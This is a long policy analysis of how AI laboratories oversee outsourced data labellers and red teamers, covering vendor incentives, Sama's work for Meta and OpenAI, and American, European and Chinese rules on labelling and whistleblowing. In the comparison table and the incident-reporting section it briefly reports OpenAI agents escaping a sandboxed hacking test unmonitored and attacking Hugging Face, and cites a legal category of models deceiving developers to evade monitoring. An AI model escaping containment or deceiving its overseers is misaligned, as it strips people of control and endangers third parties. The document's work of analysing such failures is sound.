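A rater on a fixed wage loses no pay by dividing their effort between speed and quality as the client asks. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do a moderate amount of work even without a bonus, so fixed pay can be better for the client even when output is easy to count. The same reasoning suggests using employees rather than independent contractors for work whose quality is hard to measure.

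Real raters also take pride in their work, so few would abandon care completely. But experiments support the general prediction. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2018), Hong, Hossain, List and Tanaka studied 126 workers in Chinese factories who received bonuses for quantity. With the bonus, workers on a flat wage produced much more, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Those already on piece rates produced only slightly more, with no loss of quality, perhaps because they were already taking little care.

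Gig platforms pay by the task, and some vendors refuse to pay for time above a limit, so many data workers can lose pay by taking more care. Laboratory employees mostly earn salaries, which should leave them freer to be careful, but they can still face pressure to produce. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were adding training environments faster than they could vet them.

### How much inspection makes care worthwhile

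Inspections can give workers a reason to take care. Imagine a platform that pays $5 a task. A rater who hurries finishes six tasks an hour and earns $30, while a careful one finishes four and earns $20. The platform inspects some of the work and refuses to pay for any hurried task it catches. If it catches each one with probability q, the hurried rater can expect 30(1 − q) dollars an hour. Care pays better only when

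30(1 − q) < 20, which means q > 1/3.

The platform therefore has to catch more than a third of hurried tasks. If its inspectors recognise hurried work only 60 per cent of the time, they have to inspect about 56 per cent of all tasks. If inspectors wrongly reject one careful task in ten, a careful rater expects only $18 an hour, and the platform has to catch more than 40 per cent of hurried tasks.

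The prospect of losing future work lowers these figures. Say each rejected task carries a one-in-ten chance that the rater loses the project, which would have been worth another $200 to them. Each rejection then costs an expected $20 in future earnings as well as the $5 for the task. A hurried rater can expect 6q rejections an hour, so care pays when

30(1 − q) − (6q × 20) < 20, which means q > 1/15, or about 7 per cent.

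This costs the platform much less, but it still covers more of the work than some checks do. For example, a vendor that hides 50 test items in a batch of 1,000 ratings checks only 5 per cent of the work.

The threat also works only if the rater has future work to lose. If the rater expects the project to end tomorrow, q must once again exceed a third. Victoria, the contractor whose hours fell to three in her last two weeks on a project, had little to lose by hurrying. For workers with more at stake, the threat can also do harm by discouraging them from questioning bad instructions.

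### Supervision and the risk of becoming an employer

A laboratory could supervise contractors as closely as a manager supervises a new employee, and rely less on counting their output. But courts and labour authorities often consider who controls the work when they decide who the employer is, so a laboratory that sets contractors' hours, trains them and disciplines them may become a joint employer and share some legal duties with the vendor.

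Google had a dispute of this kind over YouTube Music workers in Texas. The outsourcing firm Cognizant employed them, but in 2023 the National Labor Relations Board found that Google was a joint employer, partly because it supervised and directed their work. Google rejected the finding and refused to negotiate with their union. More than 40 of them lost their jobs when the contract ended in early 2024. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a client should specify results and leave supervision to the vendor.

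Tubaro argues that outsourcing lets AI producers benefit from data workers' labour while avoiding responsibility for managing them, supervising them and setting their pay. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, suggest that large providers may outsource labelling because they gain more from differences between countries' laws than they would from doing it themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but neither work documents a laboratory that rejected a safety check for fear of becoming an employer. According to the Sama worker Grace, Meta tracked output and breaks in Nairobi, so any such fear did not stop it from monitoring productivity.

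Better evidence comes from the American petrochemical industry. In October 1989, flammable gas escaped while a contractor's crew was doing maintenance on a reactor at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas. The explosion killed 23 people. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, then commissioned the John Gray Institute at Lamar University to do a large study of contract labour in the industry.

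*Job Safety and Contract Workers in the Petrochemical Industry* (1995), by the economist James Rebitzer, used the study's data and found that contract workers had more accidents than the plants' own employees. Training and supervision were also less effective at preventing accidents when the contractor provided them than when the plant did. Plants still left much of the training and supervision to contractors, partly because their lawyers worried that supervising contract workers directly would make the plant liable as an employer. OSHA's 1992 rule on hazardous chemical processes requires plants to consider a contractor's safety record before hiring it, explain the dangers to it and check its performance periodically.

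The finding about supervision probably carries over to AI, since a laboratory, like a chemical plant, knows its own hazards better than a contractor does. Anthropic knew which of its models could help with biological weapons, while the outside vendors that vetted people for its feedback platforms may not have. The size of the effect does not carry over. A plant can count injuries, which happen on site and often to the workers themselves. A laboratory may never trace a model's bad advice to a rating it purchased, and the person harmed is someone it doesn't know. Rebitzer's evidence also came from surveys rather than an experiment, so differences in the jobs that contractors did may explain some of the gap.

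The laboratory's legal risk also depends on what it supervises. It can log every request a contractor sends to its models without setting the contractor's hours or pay, so fear of being treated as a joint employer is a weak reason to omit this kind of monitoring.

### What a laboratory knows about its vendors' suppliers

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what one company can see of the others in its supply chain. A company may know little about firms only one or two steps away. The researchers treat accountability as an arrangement in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can impose consequences. This arrangement fails if nobody can identify whose conduct caused a problem.

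They wrote mainly about companies that build products on cloud AI services, but data labelling has the same structure. A laboratory has a contract with a vendor, the vendor may have one with a staffing firm, and the staffing firm hires the rater. The laboratory can demand background checks from the vendor, but it has no direct agreement with the staffing firm and may not know the firm exists. Google, for example, would need help from its vendor GlobalLogic to find out how GlobalLogic's staffing firms screen raters.

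Information is lost in the other direction too. Suppose a rater reports a dangerous task, and the staffing firm, the vendor and the laboratory's purchasing team each pass on 80 per cent of such reports. The share that reaches the people training the model is

0.8³ ≈ 0.51, or about half.

The 80 per cent figure is invented, but it shows how fairly conscientious firms can together lose many reports. A direct channel to the laboratory would avoid most of this loss.

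Outsiders know even less about who worked on a model. Cen and colleagues built an automated system that searched public documents for links between AI organisations. It collected more than 13,000 documents and identified about 9,700 organisations, but the researchers warn that it misses private deals. Contracts for training data are often private, so a regulator could not rely on such a system to find everyone involved.

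A laboratory can contract directly with a vendor and still not know what the vendor does. Anthropic hired the vendors for its feedback platforms but was slow to recognise how weak their vetting was. Mercor's clients could hardly have inspected the distant supplier where the Mercor breach began, but they could have asked Mercor how it vetted its own workers and software.

### Short contracts and shared vendors

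A vendor that wants better checks has to pay for them before it sees any benefit. Take a review system that costs $300,000 to set up and is worth $20,000 a month in extra business from one client. It pays for itself after 15 months. If the client renews its contract each quarter with a probability of 80 per cent, the contract will last on average

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 quarters, or 15 months,

so the vendor just breaks even. If the chance of renewal falls to 70 per cent, the average is ten months and the vendor expects to lose $100,000.

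A vendor with many clients can spread the cost of one oversight system over all of them, but each client has less reason to pay for it. A laboratory that provides a fifth of a vendor's revenue and pays for the whole system gets perhaps a fifth of the benefit, and some of the rest goes to its competitors. The laboratories could share the cost, but they would have to cooperate on something they usually keep secret.

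Short contracts also affect what workers are willing to report. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford that rates employers, found that Sama had no permanent contracts for its workers as of October 2025, even for people with several years of service. It hired them for fixed terms tied to client projects. Between contracts they could be "on the bench", waiting for a possible new contract without wages or benefits. Workers told Fairwork that they worked longer hours and didn't speak up about problems because they feared their contracts wouldn't be renewed.

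These workers had a strong financial reason to keep their jobs. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned some of 1,115 young people in Nairobi to receive Sama's training and a referral for a job there. That group went on to earn 37 per cent more a month than the comparison group. Those who received only the training had no measurable gain after two and a half years, so the benefit came from the job. As in the inspection example, workers faced the threat of losing future work. That threat was strong at Sama, and it gave people a reason both to work carefully and to keep quiet.

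Fairwork gave Sama three points out of ten in 2025, down from five in 2023. The drop may not mean conditions got worse, because the researchers had stopped awarding points for promises Sama had yet to carry out. They interviewed 32 workers, found partly through unions, and Sama did not let them visit its sites or survey all its staff. Sama made or promised 22 changes during the assessment, including a safeguard to stop managers from considering a worker's past complaints when deciding whether to renew a contract. This safeguard addressed the right problem, but Fairwork could not yet tell whether it worked.

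### Sama's work for OpenAI and Meta

Sama began in 2008 as a non-profit that offered digital work to people in poor communities. Vota says donors subsidised it heavily for its first eight years, and that clients in this sector called the social benefits "the cherry on top". They apparently chose suppliers on other grounds. Meta hired Sama in 2017 to label data, with about 1,500 people working on it. Sama later moderated Facebook posts for Meta.

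In 2019 Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, a moderator who had led an attempt to unionize. *TIME* later reported that his dismissal letter accused him of putting Sama's relationship with Facebook at great risk. Sama says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues. Even if that is true, the letter suggests that managers had one large client in mind when they responded to a complaint about working conditions.

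OpenAI hired Sama in late 2021 to label descriptions of violence and abuse that would help train a filter for its models. According to *TIME*'s 2023 investigation, Sama also collected a trial batch of 1,400 images for OpenAI in February 2022 and labelled some of them as sexual abuse of children. Sama said OpenAI had added illegal categories to the instructions after the work started. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images, that there had been a miscommunication and that it had not opened the files.

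After its staff in East Africa raised concerns about a harmful task, Sama ended all its work for OpenAI eight months early. The company said it had dismissed the people who accepted the task without proper vetting and had introduced new checks. This is a rare documented case of a vendor stopping harmful work. But Vota notes that most of the roughly three dozen people on the OpenAI work moved to lower-paid projects, and that others lost their jobs. Anyone at Sama who later found a similar problem would have had reason to expect that reporting it would lead to pay cuts and job losses again.

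Sama left content moderation in early 2023 and cut about 200 jobs. Former moderators sued Sama and Meta, alleging that the cuts were retaliation for a petition about their working conditions. They claim that Meta was also their employer, which Meta denies. Meta also argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it because it is a foreign company, but the Court of Appeal rejected this in 2024. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*, the parties agreed to mediation in August 2023, but the labour court was still postponing a ruling in February 2026.

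The claims are large. HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) puts the compensation sought at more than $1.6 billion. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (about $28 million), or over $900,000 each.

Meta paused its work with Sama in March 2026, after the reports about footage from its smart glasses, and then ended it. On April 16 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies, which was roughly a third of its workforce in Kenya. The people and companies involved explained it differently:

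| Party | Account |
|---|---|
| Meta | Sama did not meet its standards, and users had agreed that people might review their footage |
| Sama | Client projects change, nobody had told it of any failure, and it tried to persuade Meta to reconsider |
| The Oversight Lab, a group that supports the workers | Staff got only six days' notice, and they are considering legal action |
| Kauna Malgwi, a former Sama worker | Power stays with the large technology companies, while risk passes down to the workers with the least protection |

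The remarks by Malgwi and the Oversight Lab come from LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, a Greek summary of a report in *The Guardian*. Sama maintained that it had followed Kenya's redundancy rules, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. In The Standard's *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator* (2026), the company also said it paid living wages and provided counselling. Fairwork had disputed the claim about living wages, finding that Sama's pay was above the legal minimum but that its calculation of a living wage left out the cost of feeding dependants.

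Meta did not say which standards Sama had failed to meet. If they concerned the handling of private footage, Meta enforced a safety condition, but only after newspapers exposed the problem. If they concerned something else, other vendors have learned little about what Meta expects. In either case, Sama's workers could not flag a clip, although Meta could end the contract at short notice.

*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on November 9 that, according to a letter to its creditors, Sama was closing down and selling its assets because of the lawsuits. Losing Meta's contract seven months earlier must have hurt Sama too, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each contributed.

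Sama's closure points to a limit of liability. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent very large harms. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell. Suppose a vendor has $20 million in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million, but the vendor can expect to lose only $200,000, which is 1 per cent of its assets. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. A laboratory worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have to take the full $5 million into account, but only if courts could hold it liable for the vendor's actions.

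### In-house labelling and the clients that left Scale AI

A laboratory can avoid some of these problems by employing its own labellers. xAI employs "AI tutors" to label data and write examples for its Grok models. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had dismissed about 500 of them, a third of its annotation team. xAI planned to replace generalists with specialists and expand the specialist group tenfold. The dismissed tutors lost access to the company's systems the same day.

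xAI had no reason to fear becoming these people's employer, and no vendor stood between them and its managers. It could also close their accounts at once, which a laboratory cannot always do with a vendor's staff. Other problems remained. xAI told tutors to install tracking software, and their jobs proved no more secure than many contractors'. Business Insider also interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, 12 of whom said they had come across sexually explicit material, including users' requests for child sexual abuse content. In-house labelling makes it easier for a laboratory to hear about such material but does not ensure that it acts. xAI bought work from Scale AI too, so it never relied only on its own staff.

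Nobody appears to have published a comparison of in-house and outsourced labelling that covers error rates, leaks or reports of dangerous tasks. xAI's experience therefore shows what a laboratory can change by employing people directly, but it doesn't establish that xAI's training data became safer.

Clients can also change vendors when they think a risk is serious enough. Within days of Meta's investment in Scale AI in June 2025, Google turned away from the company, and Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI was ending its work with it too. OpenAI said it had begun reducing the work months earlier because it needed more specialised data, so the deal may only have sped up its departure.

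The clients seem to have worried mainly about Meta's stake in Scale AI. Business Insider did not report on Scale AI's openly shared documents until later that month, so that lapse cannot explain their decisions. They acted quickly, which shows that large buyers can enforce conditions on a vendor when they want to. It is hard to find a case of a laboratory leaving a vendor as quickly because the vendor did not review its data for safety. Meta's departure from Sama might count if Meta explained which standards it meant.

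### Whether possible harm explains the differences

A simpler explanation for uneven oversight is that laboratories may put the strongest checks where a failure would do the most damage. Stolen model weights can do far more harm than one bad label among thousands, so a laboratory that cared only about safety would still guard its weights more closely than its labels, whether employees or contractors did the work.

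The two explanations make the same predictions about model weights and ordinary ratings. Their predictions differ when contractors do dangerous work, or when employees do it with poor supervision. Several events from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison.

| Work | Who did it | Possible harm | Oversight at the time | Explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing model weights | Employees | Very high | Restricted access and limits on outgoing data | Both |
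| Comparing finished answers | Contractors | Usually low for each answer | Quality checks and time tracking | Both |
| Talking to unfiltered models on Anthropic's feedback platforms | Mostly contractors | High | Weak vetting by vendors; missed misuse | Contracts |
| Reviewing Anthropic's training environments in 2026 | Employees | High | The same review for everything in use, apparently including bought environments | Possible harm |
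| OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 | Employees | High | A sandbox, with no monitoring that caught the escape | Neither |

The feedback platforms are the best evidence that contracts affect oversight, but Anthropic had also overlooked the risk there, which may explain the failure instead. If laboratories match oversight to the harm they expect, misjudging that harm would explain both this failure and OpenAI's unmonitored hacking test.

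That version of the rival explanation fits all five cases, but it does not explain why laboratories misjudge some work. Contracts probably contribute, because a company has fewer chances to notice danger in work that another firm manages. They cannot be the only cause, because OpenAI overlooked a danger in a test run by its own staff. Five cases is also a small sample, and all of them became public because something had gone wrong or a company chose to disclose them.

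A better test would keep the work the same and change only who does it. When a laboratory moves a labelling project from a vendor to its own employees, the possible harm stays roughly constant. If the laboratory then adds safety review or monitors the work more closely, the contract must have affected oversight. Laboratories have the records to make this comparison, but none appears to have published one.

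## What the law requires at each stage

Lawmakers can require checks that a laboratory's contracts leave out. So far they have mostly placed duties on the company that develops a model and let it decide what to demand of its suppliers. Chinese rules on data labelling go further, and European labour law applies to some of the platforms that supply labellers.

The table gives the position in November 2026.

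| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | Does it reach suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025 | Companies that put such models on the EU market | Not directly |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Does not apply yet | Providers of these systems and firms that supply them | Yes, through written agreements |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Not directly |
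| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The same | Not directly |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits start in 2028 | The same | Audits must consider contractors |
| China's generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Through the provider, who must train and supervise labellers |
| China's labelling security standard | In effect since November 2025, but voluntary | Organisations that choose or agree to follow it | Yes |
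| EU Platform Work Directive | National laws due by December 2, 2026 | Digital labour platforms | Yes, for work done in the EU |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force; covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Employers and their business partners | Yes |

### Models and weights

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their corporate affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A data vendor that does not train a model of this size has no duties under the law, even if its revenue is above $500 million.

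In January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. xAI was known to meet only the computing test. Companies do not always disclose how much computation they use, and others have probably passed the threshold since.

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it, which makes the previously voluntary safety frameworks enforceable. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". That wording covers contractors whether or not a laboratory counts them as insiders. New York and Illinois use the same clause.

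However, California's law does not specify how strong the protection must be. It requires developers to describe their approach to ten subjects, none of which is data vendors, labelling or training environments. A company could therefore comply in full even if its framework ignored the people who rate its models. If the company promised to vet them and did not, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the lowest revenue at which a developer counts as "large".

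Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for any general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so it is broader in this respect. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

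That chapter explicitly covers insiders. Signatories commit to checking training data for signs of tampering and to running background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to unreleased weights or the systems that control them. The background checks would not cover a doctor who only exchanges messages with an unreleased model, because they depend on access to the weights. Most of the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms had the same kind of access as this doctor.

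### Unreleased models and incident reports

American state law has few rules for outsiders who use a model before its release. When a developer deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. But under California law, giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds research to this exception.

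The exception makes sense because, without it, a developer would have to publish a report on an unreleased model before outside testers could examine it. But it also allows a laboratory to let thousands of contractors talk to an unreleased model, with its filters off, without publishing anything.

Large developers must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their models. None of the three states defines internal use. A regulator could reasonably say that it includes use by contractors working for the laboratory, but a developer could reply that contractors are third parties, as the definition of deployment implies. Contractors' use of a model might then come under neither duty.

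The states also require reports of critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or 24 hours in all three if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of incident count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
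- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

Few of the failures of 2026 would meet these definitions. The Mercor breach may have exposed training methods, but nobody has suggested that it exposed weights. The vendors' workers who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission did not take its weights. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is harder to classify, because the agents escaped from a test of hacking ability. Whether it qualifies would depend on whether they had deceived OpenAI, whether the test was designed to provoke that, and how much the escape had raised the risk of catastrophe. Because these laws were written for disasters, a regulator who relied on them would hear little about the smaller failures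 that come first.

### Illinois audits and New York's power to add rules

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Large developers must publish a framework and undergo annual audits starting January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days before its first audit is due.

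The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material departures. The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. This assessment must cover whether the developer has appointed senior people with enough authority to make sure that the company, its employees and its contractors carry out the requirements.

An audit could uncover some of the gaps that laboratories have missed. For example, an auditor who asked which executive was responsible for the safety of a feedback platform might find that nobody was. But the audit tests compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, so if the framework leaves out vendors, the auditor has much less to test. The developer must hand over whatever materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but a vendor has no duty to open its files.

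The Illinois General Assembly also required auditors to be independent of the developers they audit. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not define a financial interest, so Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic and shares a business group with it, might have trouble qualifying as Anthropic's auditor. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

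New York may go further through regulation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original version would have imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

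The New York State Senate's amending bill (2026) creates an office within the state's financial regulator to enforce the act. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would serve safety and transparency. It probably wouldn't need a new statute to ask developers how they vet data vendors, but it is unclear whether it will, since the bill never mentions vendors.

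The New York bill also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or company may be responsible for a harm. A laboratory could use this to blame a vendor for a faulty dataset, even though the bill places no duties on the vendor. This defence is fair to a laboratory that was misled but rather generous to one that never inspected the data.

### Training data and labelling

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators. The documentation must describe the type and origin of the training data, how the provider obtained and selected it, and the steps taken to detect unsuitable sources. For a model with systemic risk, it must also describe red teaming and fine-tuning. A regulator who asks for the file could learn that a laboratory had bought 10,000 medical ratings. The Act does not specifically require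 the file to record who gave the ratings, how a vendor vetted the raters or how long they had for each answer.

The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage labelling properly, among other steps, and the technical documentation must describe labelling procedures where relevant. Article 25 requires the provider to have a written agreement with firms that supply tools, services, components or processes for the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

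Suppose a company pays a vendor to label 50,000 old job applications as strong or weak, then trains its ranking software on them. The vendor probably counts as a supplier under Article 25. The two companies would have to agree in writing on what the vendor will disclose, which could include its instructions to labellers and records of where the labellers disagreed. Critics want something close to this for all purchased training data. But the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and a laboratory that buys the same kind of labels for a general-purpose chatbot may never need such an agreement, because a chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system.

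China regulates data labelling more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have been in force since August 15, 2023. Article 8 requires providers to write clear and workable labelling rules, assess the quality of the labels and check samples for accuracy. Providers must also train and supervise the labellers, and explain their labelling rules to regulators during an inspection. The measures do not exempt a provider that sends the work to a vendor.

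A national standard, GB/T 45674-2025, gives more detail. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and covers the security of labelling platforms and tools, the labelling rules, the people who label and the checks on their output. "GB/T" marks it as a recommended standard, so breaking it is not in itself illegal. Still, Chinese companies have reason to follow such standards, because officials can use them to judge whether a company has met its legal duties.

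The approach is clearest in an earlier document, TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024 to guide companies on the 2023 measures. Under it, companies should give labellers safety training, test them before they start, and retest them periodically. Nobody should both label and review data within the same task. Companies should allow enough time for each labelling task.

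TC260-003 separates labels that make a model useful from labels that make it safe. Reviewers can check a sample from each batch of the first kind, but at least one reviewer must approve every safety label, because sampling can easily miss a rare but dangerous error. In the ibuprofen example, a reviewer would check every rating that taught the model when to warn the patient, provided the company classed those ratings as safety work. The reviewer could still repeat the labeller's mistake if both worked from the same poor instructions.

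Western laws have no close equivalent to China's labelling rules. The American statutes never mention labellers, and the AI Act treats labelling mainly as something to document. Neither would give more time to the American rater who had five minutes to judge a three-hour video. But Chinese regulators use "safety" more broadly than Western laboratories do. The 2023 measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so some of these checks serve political censorship. A Western country could adopt the training, the separate reviewers and the time allowance without the censorship.

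*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable arrangements for data governance, supply chain security and open-source AI. These three subjects share one indicator, so the figure does not show how many countries check data suppliers. The assessment used only public information, and its sample is not meant to be treated as a ranking.

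### Platform workers and the Kenyan cases

Labour law covers some suppliers that AI law does not. The EU Platform Work Directive applies to companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It includes online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. A platform based in California would have to follow the national laws that implement the directive for a labeller working in Spain, but not for one in Kenya.

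If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will presume that the person is an employee, and the platform will have to prove otherwise. Platforms must not process data about workers' emotional state or their private conversations. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of such decisions and have a person review them.

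Some of these labour protections should also help with safety. Platforms must give workers a private way to contact one another and their representatives, and must not monitor those conversations. With such a channel, the contractors whose managers could read their Slack messages could at least have discussed a suspicious task privately. But the directive does not override a valid confidentiality agreement or give workers a way to contact the laboratory.

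In June 2025, members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that writes labour treaties, decided to draft a binding convention on platform work with similar rules. They scheduled the final round of talks for June 2026. Labellers cannot rely on the convention yet, because an ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it and normally takes effect a year after two have done so.

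Kenyan courts have had to decide whether workers can sue a vendor's client. Daniel Motaung, the moderator Sama dismissed in 2019, sued both Sama and Meta. Meta asked the labour court to remove it from the case, arguing that it was a foreign company that did not employ him, but the court refused in February 2023. In a separate case brought by moderators who had lost their jobs, a judge provisionally found in June 2023 that Meta was their main employer and Sama its agent. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases against Meta could go ahead in Kenya.

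These rulings allow the moderators to sue Meta in Kenya but don't decide whether Meta owes them anything. The June 2023 finding came in a decision on temporary orders, so it could change at trial. Even so, a foreign technology company can no longer assume that a contract with a local firm will keep it out of Kenyan courts. This matters more now that Sama is closing down, since Meta may be the only defendant able to pay a large award.

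The cases concern pay, dismissal and trauma. A ruling that Meta is an employer would not by itself require it to let labellers flag private footage or question a dangerous task. But it might weaken one reason for leaving such matters to the vendor, because a client that already has an employer's liabilities risks less by supervising the work.

### Who can report a danger safely

If a red teamer reports that a platform's biological weapons filters are off when they should be on, her legal protection depends on where she works and who employs her.

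California law bars frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and from using a contract to stop them from reporting. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If one of them sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

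Large developers must also run an internal channel through which these employees can report anonymously, send them monthly updates on the investigation, and inform directors every quarter. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of the law, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, and not when they report a danger that breaks no law.

Freelancers get neither protection. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a serious gap, because laboratories often use contractors for red teaming and safety evaluation. It suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. A red teamer who works a few hours a week through an expert platform would have a much weaker case. California doesn't protect evaluation organisations from retaliation either, so a laboratory could withdraw their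 access after an unwelcome report.

The threshold for reporting a catastrophic danger is also high. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. A worker would have to estimate a flaw's consequences, which even specialists cannot predict, and might keep quiet. Under California's labour code, the state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliation, although the worker may also win damages.

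New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. The state's general whistleblower law partly makes up for this. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who report a danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken.

Illinois copied California's protection for safety staff and also amended its general Whistleblower Act. The amendment may be more useful to people at vendors. It bars an employer from punishing an employee for disclosing a violation of the new AI law in good faith, whether or not the employer committed it. On that wording, a vendor could not dismiss an employee for reporting that a laboratory had broken the law.

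Another section of the same Illinois act protects an employee who reports a serious public danger to a supervisor at an organisation that contracts with the employer, if that supervisor then tells the employer. This could protect a vendor's rater who warns a manager at the laboratory about a dangerous practice at the vendor. It may not cover staff of a subcontracted agency, which often has no contract with the laboratory. Freelancers would first have to show that the law treats them as employees.

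The EU Whistleblower Directive covers the most people. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation for a report, and companies that the whistleblower owns or works for. Cancelling a contract counts as retaliation, so an evaluation organisation could have a claim if a laboratory ended its contract because one of the organisation's staff made a report.

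| Who notices the danger | California | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's safety employee | Protected for catastrophic dangers and legal violations | The same, plus serious dangers below the catastrophic threshold | Protected for breaches of EU law |
| Another laboratory employee | Protected for legal violations only | Protected for legal violations and serious dangers | Protected for breaches of EU law |
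| A vendor's employee | Protected for legal violations, under general labour law | Protected under the general law, which can cover a warning to a client | Protected for breaches of EU law |
| A freelance labeller | Not protected | Only if the law treats them as an employee | Protected for breaches of EU law |

The European directive protects reports of breaches in certain areas of EU law, including the AI Act, but not reports of every danger. The red teamer could be taking a risk by reporting that the filters were off if no rule required them. A labeller employed by a Kenyan company in Nairobi would probably get no practical help from the directive, because European courts have little power over that employer.

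The Code of Practice partly fills the first of these gaps. Its signatories promise not to retaliate against any worker who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if the worker learned it through work for the signatory and has good reason to believe it. That could include a labeller at a vendor, but the promise binds the laboratory and not the vendor, which is usually the company that can dismiss the labeller.

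### What developers must publish about suppliers

A separate California law on training data, AB 2013, has required developers since January 1, 2026, to publish documentation of the data behind generative AI systems released since 2022, including a high-level summary. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed any of them, and the types of labels used. A reader can learn from this that a company bought labelled data, but not necessarily which staffing firm hired the labellers or what it paid them.

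The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used for training, and the Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. Large developers have to list the top 10 per cent of internet domains by the amount of data collected from them. For private datasets obtained from other companies, a general description is often enough. The template has no section on working conditions.

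New York and Illinois will require large developers to file disclosure statements covering ownership, addresses and contacts. A privately held developer will have to name anyone who owns 5 per cent of it. Neither state will require a developer to name its data vendors, even one that supplies half its training data.

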